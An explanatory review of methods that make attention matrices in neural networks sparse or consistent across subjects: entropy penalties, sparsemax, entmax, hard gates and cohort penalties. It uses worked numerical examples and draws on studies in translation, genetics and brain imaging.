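# Sparsity and consistency penalties on attention matrices: do they make deep models easier to interpret?

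## What is an attention matrix, and why would anyone constrain it?

Attention is an operation that lets a neural network's representation of one element of an input draw on its representations of other elements. The elements may be words in a sentence, patches of an image, stretches of DNA or regions of a brain scan. Each time the network applies attention, it computes a table of weights called the attention matrix. Each row stands for an element that receives information, and each column stands for an element that supplies it. Each entry, or attention edge, is the weight that the row's element gives to the column's element. The rows and columns often stand for things people can name, so researchers in many fields read the matrix as a map of what the network has learned about how those things relate. This map tends to be crowded and changes from one input to the next, so some researchers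 train networks under constraints that push most attention weights to or near zero, or that make the matrices computed from different people's data more alike.

Researchers first plotted attention matrices in machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) before translating it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this made long sentences harder to translate, so their network computed new weights over the source words for each word it wrote. They plotted these weights as a grid of French words against English ones, which looked much like the alignment a bilingual reader would draw. In translating "European Economic Area", for example, the network matched the French *zone* with *Area*, skipping the two words before it. In *Attention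 Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the attention-based design behind most of today's language models, and mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention might make models more interpretable.

### How one row comes about

A transformer turns each element's current representation into three vectors, called the query, the key and the value, using three matrices that it learns in training. To fill one row of the table, it compares the query of that row's element with the key of every element by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum, called the dot product, is large when the two vectors point the same way. The transformer divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key, because very large dot products can leave almost no signal for training. A function called softmax then raises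 the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each scaled dot product and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

Suppose each key has four entries, so the divisor is 2. If the dot products for three elements are 2.0, 1.2 and −1.0, the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5.

| Element | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
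| 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 5.15 | 1.00 | | 2.4 |

The last two columns show what the weights are for. An element's value holds the content it can pass on. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum is what the row's element receives. (Real values are vectors, with 64 entries in the original transformer; single numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

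An attention head is one such computation with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer so that different heads could pick up different relations. They stacked the layers, so each one works on the output of the layer below.

### Why an entry looks like an interaction

In self-attention, the rows and columns stand for the same elements, such as the words of one sentence. The attention matrix need not be symmetric, because queries and keys are computed with different learned matrices. For example, a pronoun's row may place a large weight on a name, while the name's row places little or no weight on the pronoun. In cross-attention, the rows and columns stand for different sets of elements, such as French words for the rows and English words for the columns.

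Cross-attention can relate two kinds of data. In *Learning Explainable Imaging-Genetics Associations Related to a Neurological Disorder*, Wang, Jacokes and colleagues (2025) use it to study autism and Alzheimer's disease. The queries come from 177 biological pathways, which are groups of genes that serve a common function in the cell, and the keys and values come from MRI measurements of brain regions. The autism data cover 210 regions, so each subject's attention matrix has 37,170 entries, and the researchers interpret a large entry as an interaction between a pathway and a region. They replaced softmax with a function that makes negative scores exactly zero and allows every entry in a row to be low, since a pathway may have nothing to do with the disease. Ignoring a scaling constant, that function would turn the three scores above into about 0.67, 0.55 and 0.

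Inferring from a large entry that a pathway and a region interact involves three claims: that the network moves information from the region into its representation of the pathway, that the network's diagnosis depends on that information, and that the pathway and the region affect each other in a living brain. The arithmetic of attention supports only the first, and even that claim needs care.

In the worked example, the third element has the smallest weight but contributes half of the total because its value is large. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. The attention matrix records only the "where". Column labels can also mislead. In Bahdanau and colleagues' network, the vector labelled *Area* already summarised the words on both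 sides of it, and in a transformer every layer after the first works on representations that earlier heads have mixed. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) cautioned that attention does not really function as a word alignment and that its weights can fall in counterintuitive places.

It helps to ask separately whether an attention matrix is easy to read, whether it accurately describes the model, and whether it accurately describes the world.

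### Why the raw tables are hard to read

Softmax contributes to this problem because the exponential of any finite score is positive, so every element gets some weight, however irrelevant. Exact zeros appear only where the designers block a connection beforehand, for example by setting the scores for later words to minus infinity to keep a language model from attending to them. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, observe that people who want a short list of elements commonly discard weights below a threshold. In the worked row, a threshold of 0.1 keeps all three elements, 0.2 drops one and 0.4 drops two. Nothing in the network determines which threshold to use, and the discarded weights were still part of the computation.

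Small weights also add up. In a row of 1,001 elements where one scores 5 and the rest score 0, the high-scoring element gets about 148 times the weight of any other but only 13 per cent of the total. The other thousand share the remaining 87 per cent. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020), which deals with image regions, suggests that these small weights can together distract the model as well as the reader. And because a row's weights must sum to one, an entry can grow merely because other scores fell. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to others.

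Transformers also produce many attention matrices. The original transformer has 18 attention layers, counting self-attention in both halves and the cross-attention between them. Each layer has eight heads, so the model produces 144 matrices per sentence. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers often study, also produces 144, from 12 layers of 12 heads. For a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), these matrices hold more than 700,000 permitted entries.

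Reading attention matrices one at a time would not be enough, because information can pass through several heads at once and through chains of heads in successive layers. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers they span. In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, information can go through any of 12 heads or bypass them all at each of 12 layers. That allows 13 to the power of 12 routes, about 23 trillion, without counting the different words each route could pass through.

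The tables also vary from patient to patient, because the network computes its attention weights from the input. *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis* (2020) describes the same problem in a related kind of network that scores brain regions. The ranking of regions can differ greatly between inputs, but the researchers want patterns shared by patients with the same condition.

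Retraining adds further variation. Training starts from random numbers, and *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) explains that deep networks can reach different solutions on the same data. Heads also have no fixed order, so head 3 in one run may correspond to head 7 in another, or may have no close counterpart. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes one family of heads as systematic in when they appear during training but not in where they appear in the network.

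### Few interactions, shared mechanisms

Researchers who want tidier matrices usually add a regulariser, or penalty, to the training loss, the quantity that training drives down. This term rewards a property other than accurate prediction. The loss becomes the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ is the regularisation strength. Suppose one version of a network has an error of 0.30 and a penalty of 5, and another has an error of 0.32 and a penalty of 2. With λ at 0.001, the losses are 0.305 and 0.322, so the more accurate version has the lower loss. With λ at 0.01, they are 0.35 and 0.34, so the tidier version does. λ therefore sets how much accuracy a designer will give up for a tidier matrix.

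A sparsity penalty rewards attention that concentrates on few entries. The hope is that only a few interactions matter, and that the penalized network will keep those and drop the rest. Wang and colleagues want their penalty to single out "the most salient interactions" between pathways and brain regions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, makes a similar case for sparse attention in language models, because ordinary attention patterns are diffuse and therefore hard to interpret and audit. A reader can check ten entries against the literature or in a laboratory, but not 37,170.

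How reasonable the hope is depends on the subject. A translated word mostly depends on a few source words, though often on more than one. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of "the man", where a translator has to look at "man" to choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* for "the". The hope is less obviously reasonable in genetics. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the heritability of neurological traits probably comes from the combined effects of hundreds of variants spread across the genome. Pooling variants into pathways may leave a few strong links or many weak ones, but a sparsity penalty would favour a short list either way.

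Most work on "sparse attention" aims to make models faster rather than easier to interpret. The number of entries in an attention matrix grows with the square of the input's length, so Vaswani and colleagues already proposed limiting each element to its neighbours in long texts. *EntmaxKV* (2026) uses exact zeros to skip computation while a model generates text. Such methods succeed if they reduce computation while maintaining the quality of the output, whether or not anyone can interpret the remaining pattern.

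A consistency penalty pushes attention matrices to be similar across a cohort, the group of subjects whose data a study uses. Researchers hope that people with the same condition share mechanisms, so that differences between their matrices are largely noise. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that each disorder has a shared set of pathways, which act differently across the brain in patients and in healthy controls, and they object that earlier cross-attention models had no way to enforce consistency between subjects. Wanting consistency is understandable when the autism data cover only 165 people, but the same paper begins by stressing that neurological disorders are heterogeneous. *TiBGL* (2023), which presents a method for analysing brain networks, distinguishes explanations that hold across subjects, which are needed for findings about a group, from markers specific to the individual, which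 are needed for personalised treatment and for detecting disease subtypes. If a diagnosis covers two diseases with different causes, a consistency penalty could obscure the difference a clinician needs to see.

Both penalties directly change how the matrix looks, which raises a problem that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe for explanations in general in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and an explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. More recently,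 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output, and Barez and colleagues find that researchers more often show how understandable their results are than how faithful they are.

A network trained under a sparsity penalty will tend to have a sparse matrix regardless of what it computes, so sparsity alone is not evidence of faithfulness. The network might shrink a weight and enlarge the matching value, as with the third element in the table, or send the same information through another head. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, and they cite attention as an example.

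An attention matrix can also be faithful to the model without being accurate about the world. Rahman and colleagues note that a network trained on brain scans may base its predictions on artefacts. A perfectly faithful matrix would then show the model relying on those artefacts. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, warn against treating structures found in a model of disease data as an account of the disease unless they recur when the model is retrained from other random starts. Even structures that recur could reflect artefacts, since every retrained copy learns from the same data.

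## How can training make attention sparse?

The usual way to make a set of numbers sparse is an L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values. It pushes every number towards zero with the same force, however small the number is, so numbers that do little for accuracy end up at zero. The penalty has no effect on ordinary attention, because softmax weights are positive and each row adds up to one. Training therefore cannot reduce the penalty on a row, which is one whether the row is (0.53, 0.35, 0.12), as in the earlier worked example, or (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

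Methods that work either penalise a quantity that differs between softmax rows, or replace softmax with a function that can produce rows that contain zeros or don't add up to one.

### Penalising how evenly a row is spread

The entropy of a row measures how evenly its weight is spread:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the weight on element j and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when one element has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n elements have equal weight. The row (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) has an entropy of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three elements. Longer rows can have higher entropy, so comparisons across lengths need a correction. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) divide entropy by its maximum, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. The example row scores 0.87 on this scale. An entropy penalty adds λ times the average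 entropy of the rows to the loss.

When training lowers the entropy H of a softmax row, it changes each score in proportion to pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H), which is positive for weights above e^(−H) and negative for weights below it. In the worked row the dividing line is 0.38, so the first score rises by 0.17 times the step size, the second falls by 0.03 and the third by 0.14. Because of the factor pⱼ, the change gets smaller as an entry shrinks. For a weight of 0.001 in a row with an entropy of 0.5, the score falls by only 0.006 times the step size. Small entries therefore shrink but never reach zero, so listing edges still requires a threshold, though the choice matters less when a wide gap separates large entries from small ones.

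A network can also lower its attention entropy, and so make the attention map look sharper, without changing how it ranks the elements. Doubling all three scores in the example turns the row into (0.67, 0.30, 0.03) and cuts the entropy to 0.74, but the elements stay in the same order. The network can do this just by making its queries and keys larger.

If λ is too high, each row collapses onto a single entry, often the one that was largest early in training, because the penalty raises the largest weights and lowers the rest. A row cannot become empty, since its weights must add up to one. This is a problem for rows that should be empty, such as the row of a biological pathway with no role in the disease.

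### Temperature and smoothness

Softmax already contains an entropy term of its own, and it works in the opposite direction. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, derive softmax as the solution to a small optimisation problem. Among all rows of non-negative weights that add up to one, softmax returns the row p that maximises

Σ pⱼzⱼ + γH(p)

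where zⱼ is the score of element j. The first term favours high-scoring elements, and the second favours an even spread. The number γ, called the temperature, sets the balance, and ordinary softmax has γ = 1. Lowering it to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the scores.

*SPEAR* (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026) lets a network learn its attention temperature, τ. The network attends to positions along X-ray diffraction patterns, which are curves whose peaks reflect how the atoms in a material are arranged. The loss includes a penalty, λ(ln τ − ln τ₀)², that grows as τ moves away from a reference value τ₀. The penalty is the same at half τ₀ as at twice τ₀, so it discourages extremes in both directions and does not itself reward sparsity. It also constrains attention only loosely, because the network can offset any change in τ by multiplying its queries by a constant, which leaves the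 attention weights unchanged.

Their second penalty discourages jagged attention by adding up the absolute differences between the weights of neighbouring positions (the total variation). The penalty is 2 when all the attention is on a single position in the middle of the curve, because the weight jumps from 0 to 1 and back. It is only 0.4 when five neighbouring positions there share the attention equally, and zero when attention is spread evenly over the whole curve. A lower penalty for blocks than for spikes suits peaks that have some width, but it also encourages attention to spread out. Only the prediction error, with some help from the temperature, keeps attention concentrated, and none of the weights reaches zero.

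Raghavan and colleagues first tested the two penalties on 500 artificial curves, each with three bell-shaped peaks and some noise. The network had to predict the height of the third peak, so the relevant part of the input was known. Without the penalties, attention was substantial on all three peaks, yet SHAP, a method that estimates after training how much each input contributes to a prediction, attributed nearly all of the prediction to the third. With the penalties, attention concentrated on the third peak, in agreement with SHAP, and the prediction error hardly changed. Heavier smoothing spread attention beyond the peak and made predictions worse.

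They then had the network predict the position of the second peak in measured patterns from a thin film whose mix of rare-earth elements varies from place to place. Attention and SHAP both highlighted the most intense peaks in the unpenalised network and the second peak in the penalised one. On the artificial curves, the penalties seem to have brought the attention map into line with what the network was already using. On the measured patterns, the SHAP result changed too, which suggests that the penalties changed what the network used.

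In the last test, the model predicted thermal conductivity, for which nobody knows the right peak in advance. The attention map highlighted a peak that the researchers had overlooked in an earlier analysis, and they then found that its position shifts systematically across the film. That position correlates only modestly with conductivity (0.32), so the attention map gave them little more than a hypothesis worth checking.

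### Penalising each entry on its own

An L1 penalty becomes usable as soon as rows no longer have to add up to one. The attention function of Wang and colleagues meets that condition. It converts each positive score x into x / (0.5 + x), so every entry lies between 0 and 1 whatever the others do. They chose a different penalty, however, which treats each entry as a probability. Imagine a coin that comes up heads with probability a, the attention entry, and a reference coin that comes up heads with probability q. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

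KL(Ber(q) ‖ Ber(a)) = q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a))

"Ber" stands for Bernoulli, the distribution of a single coin toss. The full penalty adds this up over every entry of the matrix. Wang and colleagues set q to 0.01, which gives these costs:

| Entry a | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.08 |

The penalty is high for large entries, as a sparsity penalty should be, but it also rises as entries fall below q = 0.01. An entry of one in a million is penalised more than an entry of 0.1. The penalty therefore pulls entries towards q rather than zero. It is infinite at exactly zero, so a program has to keep entries slightly above zero when it computes the penalty. The matrix can still contain zeros, because the attention function turns negative scores into zeros. Small changes to a negative score leave the entry at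 zero, so the penalty has no gradient to move the entry back towards q.

The penalty also does not favor a few strong entries over many faint ones. Suppose one of 100 entries is 0.9 and the other 99 are 0.001. Their average is close to 0.01, and most people would call the pattern sparse, but its penalty is about 3.6. If all 100 entries are 0.01, the penalty is zero. The two patterns would score about the same if the formula compared the average entry with q. Because it compares each entry with q separately, the penalty is lowest for a uniformly faint matrix, and any strong entries remain because the prediction depends on them.

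The penalty's effect depends on its weight, which Wang and colleagues set to one millionth. Their autism matrices have 37,170 entries, so the weighted penalty would be about 0.024 per subject if every entry were 0.5, and about 0.003 if every entry were 0.1. By comparison, a classifier that gives even odds to patient and control has an error of 0.69 per subject before any weighting of the classes. The pressure toward sparsity is therefore mild at first and nearly vanishes once entries fall below 0.1. To save computation, the researchers apply the penalty to only two randomly chosen subjects in each training batch.

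### Functions that produce exact zeros

Martins and Astudillo designed an attention function that can itself produce sparse weights. Their function, sparsemax, takes a row of scores and returns the non-negative weights that add up to one and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the scores. To compute them, the network subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to one.

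For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the procedure takes the elements in order, starting with the largest. It keeps the k-th element if 1 plus k times its score exceeds the sum of the first k scores:

- For the first element, 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 exceeds 1.0, so it stays.
- For the second, 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 exceeds 1.6, so it stays.
- For the third, 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5 does not exceed 1.1, so it goes.

The two surviving scores add up to 1.6. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 gives a threshold of 0.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

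Sparsemax differs from discarding small softmax weights after training because its zeros apply while the network computes. The third element supplied half of the total in the earlier example, but under sparsemax it contributes nothing, and the total falls from 2.4 to 1.3. A blank cell in the matrix therefore means that this head moved no information along that edge.

The drawback in training is that an element with zero weight receives no gradient from that row, because raising its score by a tiny amount doesn't change the output. It can return only if updates from elsewhere raise its score. This does happen, since all rows share the same query and key matrices, but an element dropped by mistake early on may stay at zero for a long time. The gradient for the remaining elements is rather crude, because it depends only on which entries are above zero. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) point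 out in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that it is therefore the same for the row (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Peters and colleagues looked for something between softmax and sparsemax. Both functions maximise the weighted sum of the scores plus a reward for spreading the weight, and they differ only in that reward. Softmax uses the entropy defined above, and sparsemax uses the Gini entropy, ½Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). With ordinary entropy, the reward per unit of weight grows without limit as an element's weight approaches zero, so every element gets some weight. With Gini entropy, the reward per unit is never more than one half, so an element with a low enough score gets none.

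A family of entropies with one adjustable number, α, connects the two, and Peters and colleagues call the resulting attention function α-entmax. Its weights have the form

pⱼ = [(α − 1)zⱼ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and τ is again a threshold that makes the weights add up to one (here it has nothing to do with temperature). Softmax is the limit as α approaches 1, and sparsemax is the case α = 2. Any α above 1 allows exact zeros. For most values a program finds τ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, but for α = 1.5 Peters and colleagues found an exact method based on sorting. On the worked scores, 1.5-entmax gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0.002. The third element barely survives, and it would drop to exactly zero if its score fell from −0.5 to −0.6.

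Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, add an explicit sparsity setting to sparsemax. The simplest version of their function, sparsegen, minimises

Σ(pⱼ − zⱼ)² − λΣ pⱼ²

The second sum is 1 when one element has all the weight and 1/n when n elements share it equally, so it can be used to distinguish softmax-like rows, unlike the L1 sum. This λ is part of the attention function, not the training loss, and can take any value below 1, including negative ones. Laha and colleagues show that the result equals sparsemax applied to the scores divided by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the scores in the worked example double, and the weights become 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The second element's weight also drops to zero once λ reaches 0.6, while all three elements have some weight if λ is below −1.6.

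| Function | Element 1 (score 1.0) | Element 2 (score 0.6) | Element 3 (score −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

These figures hold for fixed scores, but a network can change its scores during training. A network with sparsegen could multiply its queries by 1 − λ, which would give the same attention as plain sparsemax. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) makes the same point about α-entmax, whose attention can become sparser or denser at any α above 1 as the weight matrices rescale the scores. So α and λ make zeros possible or likely but do not fix their number.

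Some methods fix how many attention weights are zero. Bałazy, Struski and colleagues (2023), in *r-softmax*, modify softmax so that the designer can set the share of zeros. Top-k attention keeps the k highest-scoring elements in each row. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, object that top-k keeps the same number of elements in every row, whether the row needs many or none. They add that a small k removes elements the model needs, while a larger one leaves too many to interpret.

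### What the zeros cost, and which heads want them

Correia and colleagues gave every attention head in a translation model its own α between 1 and 2 and trained it with the rest of the model, with no reward for sparsity. In an English–German model, most of the heads they tracked first moved towards softmax, but after about a thousand training steps some reversed direction and became sparse. In the part of the model that reads the source sentence, the final α values fell into two groups, one close to sparsemax and one between softmax and 1.5-entmax. Some heads ended up weighting every word. Correia and colleagues suggest that a transformer with only sparse heads may be suboptimal, which is a reason for caution about penalties that apply equally to every head.

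Sparse attention caused little or no loss of accuracy in those experiments. On four translation tasks, models with α-entmax scored between 0.13 points lower and 0.91 points higher than those with softmax on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Training ran at 90 per cent of softmax's speed with α fixed at 1.5 and at 75 per cent with α learned.

The results of Peters and colleagues are more mixed. One of their tasks was to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into "drawn". With about 10,000 training examples per language and softmax in the output layer, switching from softmax to sparsemax attention lowered average accuracy from 93.2 to 91.0 per cent. With about 1,000 examples, it raised accuracy slightly, from 82.6 to 83.1. When the output layer was also sparse, the choice of attention function changed accuracy by less than half a point. The effect of exact zeros on accuracy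 seems to depend on the rest of the network, so results from one architecture do not reliably predict results from another.

### Selecting segments and groups

In text, a reader may prefer a highlighted phrase to scattered single words. Niculae and Blondel built this preference into the attention function, using the same sum of neighbouring differences that Raghavan and colleagues later added to their loss. Their function, fusedmax, first smooths the scores so that neighbours with similar scores become equal, and then applies sparsemax. With a smoothing strength of 0.4, the example scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 become 0.6, 0.6 and −0.1. Sparsemax then gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first two elements form a segment with equal weights and the third is excluded. Because sparsemax comes last, the smoothing does not leave small weights everywhere.

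Fusedmax makes sense only if the order of the columns is meaningful. Words and positions in a spectrum have a natural order, but a list of brain regions may not. For unordered columns, Niculae and Blondel offer oscarmax, which encourages equal weights within groups of elements anywhere in the row. They tested both functions on summarisation, translation and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and report accuracy comparable to or better than softmax. A merged segment is easier to read, but its equal weights come partly from the function. In the example, the first element's score was well above the second's, and the final row no longer shows that difference.

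### Switching edges on and off

A hard gate is a switch on each attention edge. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, developed gated attention for models that predict how objects in a scene will move, and Draye and colleagues adapted it to language models that have already been trained. The network computes the dot product of query and key as usual and then uses it twice. Softmax converts the scaled dot products into weights. Separately, the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts each unscaled dot product into a probability, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the gate is open:

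Aᵢⱼ ~ Bern(σ(qᵢ·kⱼ))

An open gate (Aᵢⱼ = 1) leaves the softmax weight unchanged, and a closed gate (Aᵢⱼ = 0) sets it to zero. In the worked example the unscaled dot products were 2.0, 1.2 and −1.0, so the gates open with probabilities of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.27. In about half of all draws, the first two gates open and the third closes, which gives the row (0.53, 0.35, 0). The remaining weights keep their size, so they no longer add up to one. In about 2 per cent of draws all three gates close and the row is empty, which cannot happen with softmax or sparsemax.

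The penalty is the expected number of open gates, Σσ(qᵢ·kⱼ), or 1.92 for this row. Draye and colleagues call it L1 regularisation, which is accurate because it is a sum of non-negative numbers. It works here because the gate probabilities, unlike softmax weights, do not have to add up to a fixed total.

An open gate adds the same penalty whether its softmax weight is 0.9 or 0.001, so a network can't lower the penalty by shrinking a weight and enlarging the matching value. Draye and colleagues chose gates partly because a penalty on softmax weights would leave small weights through which information could still flow. Lei and colleagues make a related argument against applying a threshold to softmax weights. Suppose a scene has many objects, but only one affects a given object. A softmax model can predict well as long as the relevant object has some weight, even if that weight isn't the largest,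 so any threshold may keep irrelevant edges or drop the relevant one. If training penalizes each edge instead, an irrelevant edge raises the loss without improving the prediction, and dropping the relevant edge makes the prediction worse.

Random gates are hard to train because training depends on how a small change in a score would change the output, and a gate that is either open or closed provides no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax trick solves this problem. The network adds random noise to the score and opens the gate if the sum is positive. The noise distribution is chosen so that the gate opens with exactly the intended probability. To compute gradients, the network replaces the abrupt switch with a steep but smooth curve. For example, if the score is 1.2 and the noise is −0.5, the sum is 0.7, so the gate opens and its hard value is 1. If the curve divides the sum by 0.5 before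 applying the sigmoid, the smooth value is 0.80. Draye and colleagues use the hard value for the computation itself and the smooth curve only for the gradient.

Counting edges layer by layer can understate how much information moves. Suppose that element B draws on ten others in the first layer, and A draws on B in the second. The two matrices contain eleven edges, and only one is in A's row, though A may have received information from all ten elements. Lei and colleagues therefore penalise paths. They add an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) to each layer's gate matrix, because every element also carries its own representation forward, and then multiply the matrices of successive layers. Each entry of the product counts the paths from one element to another. The example has 21 paths between different elements, with ten into B, one from B to A, and ten that reach A through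 B. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same gates and path penalty to find which parts of a system each of its parameters influences. Draye and colleagues instead add up the edges in each layer, so their penalty adds nothing for indirect paths.

### Letting an accuracy target set the strength

Adding any of these penalties to the loss requires choosing λ. The choice is delicate for gates, because a λ that is too high closes all of them. Lei and colleagues report this collapse, which leaves the model with no connections.

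Their solution is to fix the acceptable prediction error and let training find the strength. The network minimises the expected number of edges (or paths) on condition that its prediction loss L stays at or below a target τ. Training turns this into a single expression,

expected edges + λ(L − τ)

and adjusts the network to make the expression small while adjusting λ to make it large. Here λ multiplies the prediction error, not the sparsity penalty, so a high λ protects accuracy and a low λ favours pruning. That is the reverse of its usual role. The symbol τ has also changed its meaning once more and now stands for a target loss.

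The method comes from *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018), a paper on networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Rezende and Viola argued that choosing an acceptable reconstruction error is easier than guessing a good value for an abstract weight. In their algorithm, λ starts at 1 and stays positive because each training step multiplies it by e raised to a small constant times the amount by which the error exceeds the target. They smooth that amount with a moving average so that one unusual batch doesn't change λ too much.

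Suppose the target is 3.50, the current loss is 3.60 and the constant is 0.1. Each step then raises λ by about 1 per cent, and a hundred such steps multiply it by 2.7, which gives accuracy more weight. If the loss drops below the target, to 3.45, λ starts to shrink. Edges then count for more in the total, and the network closes gates until the loss rises back to the target. Lei and colleagues start with a high λ, so the model learns to predict before it begins to lose edges.

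The designer now chooses τ. Lei and colleagues set it to the loss of a fully connected model. Draye and colleagues set it slightly above the original model's loss, at 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, a larger open model that started at 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. When OLMo's loss jumped partway through training, the pressure to remove edges eased automatically and the model recovered. A looser target speeds up training but risks a worse model.

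The constraint covers only the average loss. A model can meet it while doing worse on rare inputs if it does slightly better on common ones. The model can also meet the constraint by solving the task in a new way. The sparse matrix then describes the new model and may be of little use for understanding the original.

| Method | Are the other entries exactly zero? | What sets the strength | How it fails |
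|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on softmax weights | No | Nothing, since the penalty is constant | Has no effect |
| Entropy penalty | No, only small | λ | Each row collapses to one entry; arbitrary threshold |
| Learned temperature and smoothness | No, only small | A λ for each term and the reference temperature | Blurred attention and lost accuracy; arbitrary threshold |
| Bernoulli KL on unnormalised attention | Only where the score is negative | q and λ | Uniformly faint entries; arbitrary threshold |
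| Sparsemax and α-entmax | Yes, for low enough scores | α and the scale of the scores | Dropped elements get no gradient; sometimes lost accuracy |
| Sparsegen | Yes, for low enough scores | Its own λ and the scale of the scores | Each row collapses to one entry as λ nears 1 |
| Hard gates with a fixed λ | Yes | λ | All edges close |
| Hard gates with a loss target | Yes | The target loss | Lost accuracy if the target is loose; slow training if it is tight |

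## How can training make attention agree across a cohort?

A program can compute a sparsity penalty from a single attention matrix. A consistency penalty needs at least two, so its designer has to choose which inputs to compare, which quantity should match and how to measure the mismatch. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, put these choices into one formula, which they take from earlier work by Africa and Mani:

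L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two variations of an input x, f is the quantity that should match, d measures the disagreement, and E is the average over inputs and variations. In work on the robustness of language models, Gautam and colleagues fine-tune a model so that its attention rows stay the same when someone adds misleading framing to a prompt, such as a hint about the answer the user hopes to hear. For d they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two rows from their midpoint. The rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have a divergence of 0.19. Identical rows have a divergence of 0, and rows that put their weight on entirely different elements have the maximum of 0.69.

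The original model's attention to the plain prompt is a fixed target, so training changes only the attention to the framed prompt. In a cohort, the matrices being compared come from different people, and none is known to be correct. Training therefore moves each subject's attention towards the others', and the designer has to decide how much of it should match.

### Matching every entry

The strictest design compares whole matrices. Kan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Interpretable fMRI Analysis via Functional Brain Network Generation*, apply it to tables of connection strengths between 264 brain regions. Their network learns one table per person from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in each region over time. The tables are not attention matrices, because each entry is simply the dot product of two regions' features, but the penalty would work on attention without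 any change. For each class c it measures how far the subjects' matrices Aᵏ lie from their class average μ_c:

σ_c² = (1/n_c) Σₖ ‖Aᵏ − μ_c‖²

where n_c is the number of subjects in the class and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. No entry is exempt, so individual differences survive only where they help prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

A second term, −‖μ_a − μ_b‖², lowers the loss as the average matrices of two classes move apart. Kan and colleagues call it the "group intra loss", although it compares different groups. Even with a weight of 0.001, the term can have a large effect because it sums over all 69,696 entries of a matrix. If two class averages differed by 0.1 at every entry, it would lower the loss by about 0.7, which is roughly the classification loss of a model that gives two classes even odds.

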